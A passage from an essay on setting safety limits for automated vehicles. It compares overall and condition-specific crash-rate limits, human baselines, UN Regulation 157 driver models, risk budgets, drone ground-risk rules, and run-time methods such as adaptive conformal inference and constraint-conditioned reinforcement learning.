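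ISO 21448 also has a safeguard of this kind, in the clause on whether a function can achieve SOTIF, which Putze and colleagues quote. The clause requires that the residual risk be lower than the acceptance criteria and that there be "no known scenario that could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". A developer who knows that the policy endangers road crews therefore cannot rely on the average alone. But the safeguard covers only known scenarios and sets no numerical limit for unreasonable risk, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same work zone and both claim to have followed the clause.

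### Who divides the conditions, and when

The result of any rule that tests conditions separately depends on how the conditions are divided. Merging rain and work zones let the invented policy pass the comparison with human drivers. Under a limit of 10, counting work zones as clear-weather driving also lets it pass, because the combined crash rate is 4.6.

A critic of the policy can do the opposite and divide a condition until part of it fails. Clear weather passes easily, with 4 crashes per million km. But if 5% of that distance is driven into low sun, and the rate there is 30, clear weather contains a condition that fails. The critic can then divide further, into low sun on wet roads or low sun near schools. Unless the risk is the same everywhere, a finer division will reveal places where it is above the average. In the extreme case, the last ten metres before each collision could be a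 condition, and every system that ever crashes would fail.

A supporter of separate limits can reply that a condition must be recognisable before a crash. This requirement allows low sun and work zones, which a car can detect and respond to, but excludes "the last ten metres before a collision", which nobody can identify in advance. Perhaps it should allow low sun, since a car that crashes far more often in low sun has a real weakness. Still, many ways of dividing driving into conditions meet the requirement, and the verdict can depend on which one the regulator uses.

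Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the division before seeing the test results. Conner describes operating domains as limits that engineers spell out for their own systems. If the Guard used those domains, developers would partly control how strict the Guard was.

A list of conditions drawn up in advance will also miss some dangers. Koopman and Widen describe an NHTSA investigation of crashes in which cars using a driving automation system collided with emergency vehicles. The crashes eventually numbered at least 14, with 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall addressed this pattern rather than a single reproducible defect. A regulator that had divided the roads only by weather and road type would have had no separate figure for emergency scenes.

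One solution is to fix a list of conditions before release and add to it when crash records show a new pattern. But anyone who searches those records for enough patterns will find some that are due to chance. A new condition should therefore be added only if there is a plausible reason it would cause crashes, or if the same excess of crashes appears in data collected after someone proposed it.

The fairness argument also raises a harder problem, because it is about people, while a condition is usually a type of place or weather. Suppose human drivers have 28 crashes per million km in work zones, three of which injure a worker. A new policy has only 20 crashes per million km there, but six injure a worker, which doubles the risk to the road crew. To protect the crew, the regulator needs a limit on injuries to workers as well as one on crashes there. This is a reason to divide by group, as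 the British draft does. Some respondents to the department's call for evidence wanted incident data broken down by type of road user for the same purpose.

### One number for easy and hard conditions

Using a single limit for every condition can also increase crashes in rain. If the limit bars the policy from driving in rain, people drive instead, and they have 18 crashes per million km compared with the policy's 12. Of every 100 million km of traffic, 9 million km are in rain, so the ban causes 54 additional crashes.

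The following totals assume that people can safely take over wherever the policy may not drive.

| Rule | Where the policy drives | Crashes per 100 million km |
|---|---|---|
| Overall limit of 10 | Everywhere | 528 |
| Limit of 10 in every condition | Clear weather | 550 |
| No worse than human drivers in each condition | Clear weather and rain | 496 |

Applying the same limit in every condition gives the worst result of the three. It protects road crews from the policy but exposes everyone on wet roads to human drivers who crash more often.

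A defender of the limit can answer that developers do not have to accept the ban. They could make the car drive more slowly in rain until its crash rate fell to 10, which would prevent 72 crashes compared with human driving. This is a good reason to put pressure on developers. But if they cannot reach 10, or need several years to do so, human drivers will continue to crash at their higher rate in the meantime.

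To admit every system that is at least as safe as human drivers in work zones, the limit would have to be raised to 28 crashes per million km, but it would then also admit a system that crashes that often in clear weather, three times the human rate. A single limit can avoid both rejecting systems that are safer than human drivers and admitting systems that are less safe only if human drivers are about equally safe everywhere. But Koopman and Widen cite a fivefold difference in death rates per mile between types of road in Pennsylvania. They ask for comparisons with human drivers in similar conditions, and principle 10 of the British draft also includes this.

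Comparing the policy with human drivers in each condition fits the fairness argument better, because it keeps automation from making any condition more dangerous than it already is. But it leaves existing inequalities in place. A system could expose road crews to the human rate of 28 and still pass, although people on clear roads face a rate of only 9. The European ethics report recommends that automated vehicles help to correct such inequalities, and someone who agrees may want the same limit everywhere as a long-term goal.

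Protecting people equally would still mean setting different limits for different conditions. Under MEM, for example, the hourly limit depends on how many hours a year a person is exposed. A road worker who spends 1,500 hours a year beside automated traffic would need a limit of one death per 150 million hours, five times stricter than the limit of one per 30 million for someone who spends 300 hours a year in an automated car.

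## Different limits for different conditions, set before release

A limit of 10 crashes per million km bars the hypothetical policy from driving in rain, even though it crashes less often there than the people who would drive instead. Supporters of condition-specific limits would set a separate limit for each condition before release and keep it fixed during operation. They argue that driving is harder in some conditions than in others, and that a failure endangers more people in some places than in others, so the same limit can be lenient in one condition and strict in another.

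Someone has to justify setting different limits for different conditions. Existing methods base the limits on how well people drive in each condition, what a competent driver could have avoided, shares of a fixed risk budget, or how many people a failure would endanger.

### The human record in each condition

The simplest rule sets the limit for each condition at the human crash rate in that condition. It allows the hypothetical policy in rain (12 crashes against 18 for human drivers) but not in work zones (60 against 28). This verdict differs from those given by the overall limit and by the single limit applied to every condition. More testing would not resolve the disagreement, because all three verdicts already assume exact crash rates.

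The argument for basing each condition's limit on the human crash rate in that condition is that it compares like with like. Suppose a company operates only in clear weather and its cars crash 9.5 times per million km. That is better than the human average of 10 across all conditions, but worse than the human rate of 9 in clear weather. Another company operates in a city where half the distance is driven in clear weather, 30% in rain and 20% in work zones. If its cars match human drivers exactly in each condition, they average 15.5 crashes per million km and fail a limit of 10, even though replacing human drivers with them would not change the crash rate. With a separate human baseline for each condition, the first company's cars would fail and the second's would pass.

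A system that meets the human rate in every condition also meets the human average for any mix of those conditions. But meeting the average doesn't guarantee that a system meets the human rate in each condition, and the invented policy exceeds it in work zones.

The weak point is the distance data. Police reports can record that it was raining when a crash happened, but analysts have to estimate how far people drove in rain. Suppose human drivers crash 162 times over 9 million km driven in rain, or 18 times per million km. An analyst who estimated the distance at 6 million km would calculate a rate of 27, and a policy with a rate of 25 would pass even though it crashes more often than human drivers.

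Average crash rates also include drunk and distracted drivers. A UN forum chose a stricter comparison in June 2026, when it approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Crash statistics do not separate out competent drivers, so regulators need another way to estimate how well those drivers would perform.

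### What a competent driver could have avoided

UN Regulation No. 157 uses a simulated driver for this purpose. The regulation, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, applies to automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h. An annex covers three kinds of dangerous event: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The speeds, the gap and the other vehicle's sideways movement define each case.

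*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, published by the JRC, explains that the models separate cases in which the automated system has to avoid an accident from cases in which it can only make the accident less severe. A case is preventable if the simulated driver avoids a collision and unpreventable if the simulated driver crashes. The system is therefore allowed no collisions in preventable cases, while the model sets no limit for unpreventable ones.

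The annex contains two models. In the first, the driver notices a cut-in when the other vehicle has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking at 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below two seconds.

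Suppose the car is travelling 20 km/h faster than a vehicle that cuts in. The gap shrinks by about 6.4 m before the model driver begins to brake and by another 3.6 m before the speeds match. The collision is preventable if the gap is more than about 10 m when the driver notices the movement. At a difference of 40 km/h, the gap must be more than about 24 m.

These figures assume a dry road with good grip. The annex allows further parameters, such as friction, road curvature and lighting. If a wet road halved the available braking, the boundary at a difference of 20 km/h would move from about 10 m to 12 m, so a cut-in at 11 m would be preventable only on a dry road. The rule therefore loosens the requirement in rain without anyone choosing a separate number for rain. The calculation ignores that a competent driver would also slow down in the rain, but the regulation separately requires the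 system to adapt its speed to bad weather.

The main text of the regulation contains a simpler test for cut-ins. The system must avoid the collision if

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where TTC is the time to collision and v is the closing speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second leaves about a third of a second before full braking has to begin. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the required time is 0.81 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 4.5 m. This gap is smaller than the model's 10 m because the formula applies later, when the other vehicle's front tyre is already 0.3 m over the lane marking. The test also assumes that the other vehicle keeps a constant speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

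The second model in the annex represents a driver who anticipates trouble. This driver brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s², when a gap begins to look unsafe, and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is close. The two models can classify the same cut-in differently, and the annex allows guidance from either.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models against real drivers. They took 38 cut-ins from an American study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on public roads, all near-crashes in which the driver had braked in time. They reconstructed the two vehicles' movements and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three cases. The second braked much earlier, possibly because it reacted too strongly to small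 sideways movements.

A manufacturer using the first model could therefore class three collisions as unpreventable even though ordinary drivers had avoided them. But the sample favours the human drivers, because it contains only events in which they avoided a collision. It also excludes cases in which the driver was distracted or steered instead of braking. The study shows that the first model can be too lenient in particular cases, but not that it performs worse than competent drivers across all cut-ins.

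Judging individual cases also leaves out how the car got into them. A car that overtakes slow queues at high speed will meet more sudden cut-ins than one that slows down beside them. The faster car could avoid every preventable collision and still crash often because it keeps entering situations that nobody could control. The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk is broader. As Nolte and colleagues note, it refers to the overall level of risk. A test based on preventable cases therefore also needs a limit on total risk.

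### Dividing a fixed budget

In *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020), Warg, Johansson and colleagues at a Swedish research institute and automated driving companies set a maximum total frequency for outcomes in each class of severity. They limit outcomes because, in their view, developers cannot list every situation that an automated vehicle might meet, and cannot treat the frequency of those situations as fixed when the vehicle's own decisions affect it.

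The classes can include events without injuries, such as passing so close to a pedestrian that the person has to jump aside. Developers then sort every possible incident into types that do not overlap and together leave nothing out. Each type gets its own maximum frequency, and that maximum becomes a safety requirement. For every severity class j, the contributions of all n incident types must satisfy

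f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j)

where f(j,k) is how often incident type k leads to harm of severity j, and F(j) is the budget for that severity.

The following example covers only collisions with pedestrians, each counted as one injury or death. All figures are invented and are per billion hours of driving.

| Incident type | Permitted collisions | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
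|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| 10 to 70 km/h | 100 | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Total | 1,100 | 720 | 375 | 5 |
| Budget | – | 1,000 | 400 | 10 |

If the developers could reduce slow collisions only to 1,200, these would cause 360 moderate injuries, and other incidents would have to cause fewer than 40. The limit on faster collisions would then have to fall from 100 to about 53. Developers can allow more incidents of one type by allowing fewer of another, but they may not exceed the budget for any severity class. To do this calculation, they must know how often a slow collision causes a light or a moderate injury. Warg and colleagues think traffic injury data can supply these proportions.

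They apply one norm to the whole ODD, and the vehicle may adapt its driving to stay within it. They do not divide the budget by operating condition, though the same arithmetic would work. With an average limit of 10 crashes per million km, the budget for 100 million km is 1,000 crashes. Work zones account for 1 million km of that, so if the developers allot them 28 crashes, the limit there equals the human rate. If they allot 60, the invented policy meets the limit. The extra 32 crashes are only 3.2% of the total budget, but they more than double the permitted crash rate in work zones. The same share of the budget would raise the limit even more in a rarer condition.

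A fixed total risk budget is therefore little help in judging whether its division is acceptable. Warg and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a system that causes few deaths overall, but whose developers assign all of them to collisions with children because children are harder to detect. They doubt that anyone would accept such a division. They also leave the size of the budget open. Society and customers would set a political upper limit on risk, and the norm should require at least the level of safety that the state of the art can achieve.

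Abbaspour and colleagues propose a finer division, with a threshold for each chain of causes that can lead to a hazard. This lets developers connect a particular weakness to a particular test. But if they set these thresholds one by one, they still have to check that the permitted risks add up to no more than the total allowed.

### More people below, fewer failures allowed

Drone regulators adjust the permitted failure rate to the number of people at risk, using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) published by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Version 2.5, released in 2024, sets the same target for risk on the ground wherever a drone flies, which is no more than one death per million flight hours among people not involved in the operation.

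The expected number of deaths per hour is the rate at which operators lose control of the drone, multiplied by the number of people in the area it hits and by the probability that each of them dies. Suppose a crash kills everyone within an area of 100 m². The target then allows the following rates of loss of control.

| People per km² | Deaths per crash | Permitted losses of control |
|---|---|---|
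| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 per 100 hours |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 per million hours |

The operator uses a table to find the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the population density along the route. The class rises by one with each roughly tenfold increase in density. The operator can lower it, for instance by fitting a parachute that softens the impact. This class and a separate rating for the risk of hitting other aircraft determine which of six assurance levels applies. At higher levels, the operator must provide stronger evidence about the drone's design, its maintenance and the crew's training.

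SORA thus accepts the same harm per flight hour everywhere and varies the reliability it requires. Individuals can still face very unequal risks. If operators used their full allowance, the only resident of a rural square kilometre would face a one-in-a-million risk of death for each hour that a drone flew overhead. Ten thousand city residents would share the same total risk, so each would face one in 10 billion. Someone who accepts the fairness argument would also want a limit on the risk to each person.

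The method also assumes that a drone's failure rate does not depend on how many people are below. This is reasonable for motor failure, which is no more likely over a city than over a field. But a learned policy for a delivery robot or a car may fail because a street is crowded, for example when pedestrians hide one another from its cameras. Regulators could still ask for greater reliability in crowded streets, but developers would have to measure reliability there instead of applying a failure rate measured on empty roads.

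### Why equal risk is rarely the cheapest division

The methods described so far set limits according to danger or exposure. An economic argument instead bases each condition's limit on the cost of making that condition safer, for example through better sensors, longer journeys or more testing.

Let wᵢ be the exposure share of condition i, rᵢ its crash rate, and cᵢ(rᵢ) the cost per km of keeping the crash rate at that level. The aim is to minimise the average cost,

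Σ wᵢ × cᵢ(rᵢ)

while keeping the average risk at a chosen value R:

Σ wᵢ × rᵢ = R

If preventing one more crash costs €1 million in rain and €2 million in clear weather, developers could save €1 million by preventing one more crash in rain and allowing one more in clear weather. The total number of crashes would stay the same. Developers could keep shifting risk this way until the marginal cost of reducing it, −cᵢ′(rᵢ), was equal in every condition, at which point the total cost would be lowest.

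If two conditions have equal exposure, and achieving a crash rate of r costs 1/r per km in the easier one and 9/r in the harder one, the marginal costs of reducing r are 1/r² and 9/r². When both crash rates are 10, the same small reduction costs nine times as much in the harder condition. The marginal costs are equal when the crash rate in the harder condition is three times that in the easier one, which for an average of 10 means rates of 15 and 5.

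| Division | Easier condition | Harder condition | Average risk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risk | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Cheapest for an average risk of 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Safest for an average cost of 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 0.5 |

The unequal division saves a fifth of the cost. If the developers spend the saving on safety, they can reduce the average risk to 8. Requiring equal risk would then lead to 25% more crashes for the same money. Equal limits are cheapest only if the marginal costs happen to be the same at the same level of risk.

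Engineers use the same idea in motion planning. In 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed *Iterative Risk Allocation* for vehicles whose movement is partly random, for example because of wind. The planner has to satisfy a chance constraint, which limits the probability of violating any safety constraint along the whole path. It gives each safety constraint a share of that probability. If the shares add up to no more than the limit, and each constraint's probability of violation stays within its share, the whole path meets the limit.

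The planner starts with a fixed division of the risk allowance, such as equal shares, and finds the best path. Where the path stays further from an obstacle than its share requires, the planner moves some of the unused share to places where a tight limit forces a poor detour, then plans again. The new path is never worse than the previous one, because the previous one is still permitted. A racing car, for instance, would use little of its risk allowance beside the wall on a straight and more in a corner, where a shorter line saves time.

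The economic argument is a reason to reject equal limits, but it does not show that a regulator should set different ones. Under an overall limit, developers can look for the cheapest division themselves, and they know more about their costs than a regulator does. To choose rates of 5 and 15, the regulator would need both cost curves. The motion planner can also calculate each share from a model of the wind or other disturbance, whereas developers of a learned policy first have to find out how often it fails in each condition.

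The cheapest division can also put a large share of the risk on a few people. The calculation above assumes that developers pay for safety by the kilometre. If they instead pay a one-off cost for each condition, such as the cost of collecting training data, preventing a crash costs more in rare conditions. Suppose clear weather makes up 90% of the distance and work zones 1%, and the one-off cost of reaching a crash rate r is k/r in both. The cheapest division would then allow a crash rate about 9.5 times as high in work zones as in clear weather, and road crews would bear the extra risk only because less of the driving happens there.

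### Conditions in which people also drive badly

Critics object that limits based on human crash rates are too lax wherever people drive badly. Suppose the human crash rate in work zones is 28 because many drivers speed. The developers of a machine that always obeys the speed limit might get its rate down to 15 with little effort, but a limit of 28 gives them no reason to try.

The objection justifies requiring a machine to be safer than human drivers where that is achievable, but not banning one with a crash rate of 27, since people would then drive instead, at a rate of 28. A regulator could treat the human rate as a maximum and also require any further reduction that is reasonably practicable, which is the ALARP principle. In the example, this would keep the invented policy out of work zones, where its crash rate is 60, and oblige the developers of a better policy to go below 28 if they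 could at reasonable cost.

A simulated competent driver removes some of the leniency, because the simulation excludes drunk driving and phone use. But it still has human physical limits, such as a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. According to the annex to Regulation No. 157, an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that a person could not. A system that reacts faster than the simulated driver can avoid some of these collisions, but the classification does not require it to. Here too, a regulator who wanted the system to use its full ability would need to add a requirement.

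Human baselines also go out of date. If emergency brakes and other driver assistance reduced the human crash rate in rain from 18 to 11, a policy admitted with a rate of 12 would crash more often in rain than human drivers. A limit set before release therefore needs a review date. Unlike a run-time limit, the revised limit would apply to every journey until the next review.

### Developers who choose their own limits

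Condition-specific limits add no constraint if developers can choose them after seeing the results. Suppose a regulator requires an average of at most 10 and lets the developers of the invented policy set the limit for each condition. They could propose limits of 9 in clear weather, 13 in rain and 65 in work zones. The weighted average of these limits is 9.92, and the policy passes in every condition. For this policy, the three limits are no stricter than the overall limit, but they make it look as if the policy had passed three separate tests.

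Developers could gain a similar advantage by choosing the benchmark. In the near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied, a system judged against the first driver model in Regulation No. 157 would have been excused for three collisions that human drivers avoided. A manufacturer whose system is slow to react would prefer that model to one that brakes earlier.

The new UN rules may leave more room for such choices. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which the manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the standard of a competent and careful driver. According to *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a page on the vehicle regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal allows different approaches, including reference drivers and rules of behaviour, and asks manufacturers to account for national differences. This flexibility is useful because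 a driver model built for motorway cut-ins cannot be used to judge a car at a city crossing. However, two manufacturers could use different reference drivers as their benchmark for the same crossing.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records another proposal, which would remove lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if authorities had already approved them under the new regulation. If both proposals took effect, a manufacturer might be able to replace the published driver models with a benchmark that the manufacturer itself would have to justify.

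The rules are not yet final in every form. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after the June vote. But according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the draft regulation on approving automated vehicles reached the Secretary-General on 28 July and is subject to a six-month period for objections, so it cannot count as adopted before late January 2027.

Regulators can prevent much of this selection by fixing the benchmark and the limits before the final tests, and by requiring developers to justify any later change without using the test results. They can also keep an overall limit alongside the separate ones. In the three-condition example, limits of 9, 18 and 28 with an overall limit of 5 would exclude a policy that only matched human drivers everywhere. They would also bar a policy from work zones if it crashed 60 times per million km there, even if its average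 were excellent.

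## Limits that change while the system operates

A limit set before release is the same for every work zone, whether a crew is standing next to the traffic or the site is deserted. A system with run-time limits can respond to each site by changing its speed, its distance from other road users, the level of uncertainty at which it stops relying on its perception, or its decision to continue.

None of these changes has to alter the acceptable level of harm. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) calculate the safety margin around a vehicle from a fixed risk threshold, which limits the probability that the margin is too small. If a distance measurement has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, a threshold of 1% requires an extra margin of about 2.3 m. If rain doubles the standard deviation,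 the extra margin grows to about 4.7 m while the threshold stays at 1%.

In most proposals for run-time adaptation, the system changes its behaviour to meet a fixed limit. A system that instead raised the limit during a journey, and so accepted more harm, would need a different justification.

### The objection to worst-case design

Supporters of run-time adaptation object to designing for the worst case, which is how engineers usually deal with an uncertain environment. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argue that this leads to assumptions so strict that nobody could develop autonomous systems at a reasonable cost. They want the system to assess its current risk and optimise its performance accordingly.

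In a hypothetical example, a car drives past parked vehicles, and the limit is 5 collisions with pedestrians per million km. Pedestrians are equally likely to step out at any distance up to 40 m ahead, and the car hits anyone who steps out within its stopping distance. On a busy street, 20 people step out per million km, so the car must be able to stop within 10 m to meet the limit. On a quiet street, only 10 do, so it can take up to 20 m to stop. The car takes 0.3 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 m/s² if the road behind is clear, but at only 3 m/s² if another car is following closely.

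| Street | Longest stopping distance | Top speed, road behind clear | Top speed, car close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 10 m | 33 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Quiet | 20 m | 50 km/h | 36 km/h |

A car designed for the worst case, a busy street with another car close behind, would be limited to 25 km/h everywhere. A car that could recognise its situation could drive at 50 km/h on a quiet street with nobody behind it and still meet the risk limit.

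However, the slower car is safer than the limit requires. On the quiet street, with hard braking available, it would hit about 1.5 pedestrians per million km at 25 km/h, compared with 5 at 50 km/h. This adaptation therefore uses up a safety margin that worst-case design would have kept. That is not a problem if society has agreed that 5 is acceptable, but under the ALARP principle the developers would have to show why the car could not reasonably drive more slowly.

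### Estimating the risk of the present situation

To adapt in this way, a vehicle needs an estimate of its current risk. Dynamic risk assessment methods produce this estimate during operation. Many of them use only the positions and speeds of other road users to predict what they will do. Reich and Trapp's *SINADRA* (2020) proposes a framework that also uses knowledge about the surroundings, as human drivers do.

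A driver who sees a pedestrian waiting at a crossing expects the car ahead to brake, even if it has not slowed yet. SINADRA represents this kind of knowledge in a Bayesian network, a graph of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Developers build and check the network before release, and the vehicle feeds observations into the network while driving. If the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary ten-second stretches, but in 1 of every 20 when a pedestrian is waiting, the vehicle can leave a larger gap as soon as it sees the pedestrian.

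Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into open-source software. The software classifies the situation, uses the network to predict what the other driver intends, generates a range of possible trajectories and calculates the risk from them. They demonstrated it in CARLA, a driving simulator, by estimating the risk that a vehicle ahead would brake. Two Fraunhofer institutes and the University of York later developed a dynamic risk management system as part of a larger safety architecture. According to Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), its purpose is to protect road users without a loss of speed.

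Other researchers learn the risk estimate from data. Patel (2024), in *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, trained models on simulated motorway driving to predict how severe an accident would be and how well someone could control the situation. Engineers normally assign these ratings by judgement before release. A learned monitor can respond to combinations of conditions that no engineer listed. However, if the monitor and the driving policy learned from similar data, both may fail in the same rare conditions. A low risk estimate in a work zone would then be weak evidence that the work zone was safe.

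### Driving to a fixed risk norm

Magnus Gyllenhammar, an engineer at the Swedish driving software company Zenseact, and his co-authors use the quantitative risk norm to turn risk estimates into limits on how a vehicle drives. The norm sets a maximum frequency for each severity of harm. In their approach, which they call precautionary safety, the vehicle estimates how likely each kind of accident would be if it drove in a certain way, compares the result with the norm, and rules out behaviour that would exceed it.

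The calculation has to cover several kinds of accident together, because trying to avoid one can cause another. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues) gives the example of a pedestrian who walks into the road in front of an automated car while another vehicle follows the car. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but may cause a rear-end collision. With no vehicle behind, the car may brake harder and can therefore drive faster within the same norm. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general version that covers separate limits for accidents, injuries and deaths, and tests it in simulation on the same two kinds of collision.

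The permitted speed also depends on how much the developers know. *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2022) uses statistical confidence limits instead of best estimates, so that a lack of data makes the vehicle more cautious. In the street example, suppose the fleet has seen two people step out in 200,000 km on quiet streets. The best estimate is 10 per million km, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 31, which allows only 26 km/h. After 20 sightings in 2 million km, the estimate is still 10 but the upper limit has dropped to about 15, so the car may drive at 40 km/h on the same street under the same norm.

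This approach depends on the models behind it. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) breaks the safety argument into 20 goals and marks those that still need research. These include reliable estimates of what the perception system can do, especially if it is learned, and a simplified risk model fast enough to use in the vehicle. The paper also describes the method's ability to scale to every kind of accident as unproven. So far, work on the method has shown that adapting to a fixed norm is possible in simple cases, but not that a real car meets the norm by doing so.

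They mainly apply the norm to a whole fleet, but note that the same method can also limit risk in specific situations. Such limits would stop a fleet from making up for fast driving past road crews by driving cautiously elsewhere.

### Margins that follow the error rate

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method for keeping the error rate of predictions near a chosen level when the data change in unknown ways. The method does not require a model of why conditions change.

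Adaptive conformal inference builds on ordinary conformal inference. Suppose a robot predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers compare 1,000 earlier predictions with what happened and find that 90% were off by less than 0.8 m. They draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 m around each new prediction. The circle will contain the pedestrian about 90% of the time if the new data resemble the old. If people start to move less predictably in the rain, the circle will miss them more often.

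The adaptive version keeps the target error rate α, here 10%, but works with a second value, αₜ, which it updates after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The term errₜ is 1 if the circle missed the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the method reacts. With γ = 0.005, the value in the original experiments, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Lowering αₜ enlarges the circle, because the robot then uses a higher percentile of the earlier errors.

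For any sequence of data, the share of misses over T predictions satisfies

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

If αₜ starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 10,000 predictions, the share of misses must be between 8.2% and 11.8%, which is within 1.8 percentage points of the target.

The proof first shows that αₜ stays close to the range from 0 to 1. If αₜ falls below 0, the method predicts that the pedestrian could be anywhere, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ rises above 1, the method rules out every position, so it must miss and αₜ falls again. The positive and negative steps must therefore nearly cancel out, which is possible only if the share of misses is close to α. This result holds even for a useless predictor, but the predicted area may then cover the whole street, and a robot that must keep out of it cannot move.

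Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices and on the 2020 American presidential election, where they predicted votes in about 3,000 counties in order of time zone. With a fixed threshold, predictions missed more often than intended when the results moved to a new time zone, whereas the adaptive threshold kept coverage near 90%. Neither test involved physical danger, and in both the correct answer was known before the next prediction.

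In motion planning, a robot must wait three seconds to check a prediction made three seconds ahead. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to such delays. Its planner treats the predicted areas as obstacles and plans a path around them, as shown with a simulated drone avoiding a flying frisbee. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Jianpeng Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds similar uncertainty estimates to the inputs of a learned policy, so that a robot can learn to keep its distance from pedestrians whose movements it cannot predict well.

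A miss in these systems occurs when a pedestrian steps outside the circle, which need not cause a collision because the pedestrian may be moving away from the robot. The 10% target is therefore an operating threshold. To derive a crash rate from it, developers would need to know how often a miss leads to harm.

### Errors that gather in a rare condition

The bound applies to the average over all predictions, so it has the same weakness as an overall limit on risk. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 predictions concern a road worker stepping out from behind a barrier. If the circles missed the worker all 100 times and also missed 900 of the other 9,900 people, the total would be 1,000 misses, or 10%.

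The update rule offers little protection if the danger is brief. If the robot makes ten predictions per second, a worker who steps out for one second can cause ten misses in a row. These lower αₜ from 0.1 to 0.055, so the circle reaches its full size only when the worker is back behind the barrier. The robot is then more cautious on a clear road until the next 90 correct predictions bring αₜ back to 0.1. In a long stretch of fog, the method has time to adapt. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that the error rate may differ from the target in some states of the environment. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than those of other conformal methods because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

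*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) presents a method that adjusts the step size over time so that the limit can change faster when necessary. The method is meant to give good results in every period of a given length, not only in the long run. This helps if a rare condition lasts, as a week of snow does, but less if it consists of single seconds scattered over a year.

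Another is to keep a separate αₜ for each condition and update it only there. Accuracy elsewhere could then no longer offset misses in work zones, but the bound would depend only on the number of predictions made in work zones. With 100 such predictions, the bound of 181/T exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. To reach the earlier precision of 1.8 percentage points, the system would need 10,000 predictions in work zones, or a million in total. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to groups that overlap, such as rain and work zones. This method, too, protects only the groups that someone has defined and that the system can recognise.

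### Policies that take the limit as an input

Changing a margin around a learned policy is easier than changing the policy itself. In constrained reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, such as progress along a route, while keeping an expected cost, such as the number of near misses, below a threshold d. A common method is to maximise

reward − λ × (cost − d)

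and to increase the penalty λ as long as the cost exceeds d. By the end of training, the policy has learned one compromise between progress and caution. The threshold itself appears nowhere in it. An operator who later lowers d from 20 to 10 changes a number in the training program, but the vehicle drives as before. The engineers would have to train the policy again or keep a separate one for each threshold.

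In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yihang Yao, Zuxin Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the policy the threshold as an input along with its observations. They trained it at a few thresholds and estimated the rewards and costs at others, so that a single policy could follow thresholds it had not trained on. It outperformed the methods they compared it with on safety and reward in simulated control tasks. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pursued the same aim using only recorded data in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. This is closer to what makers of road vehicles need, because it would be unsafe to let a car learn by trial and error on the road.

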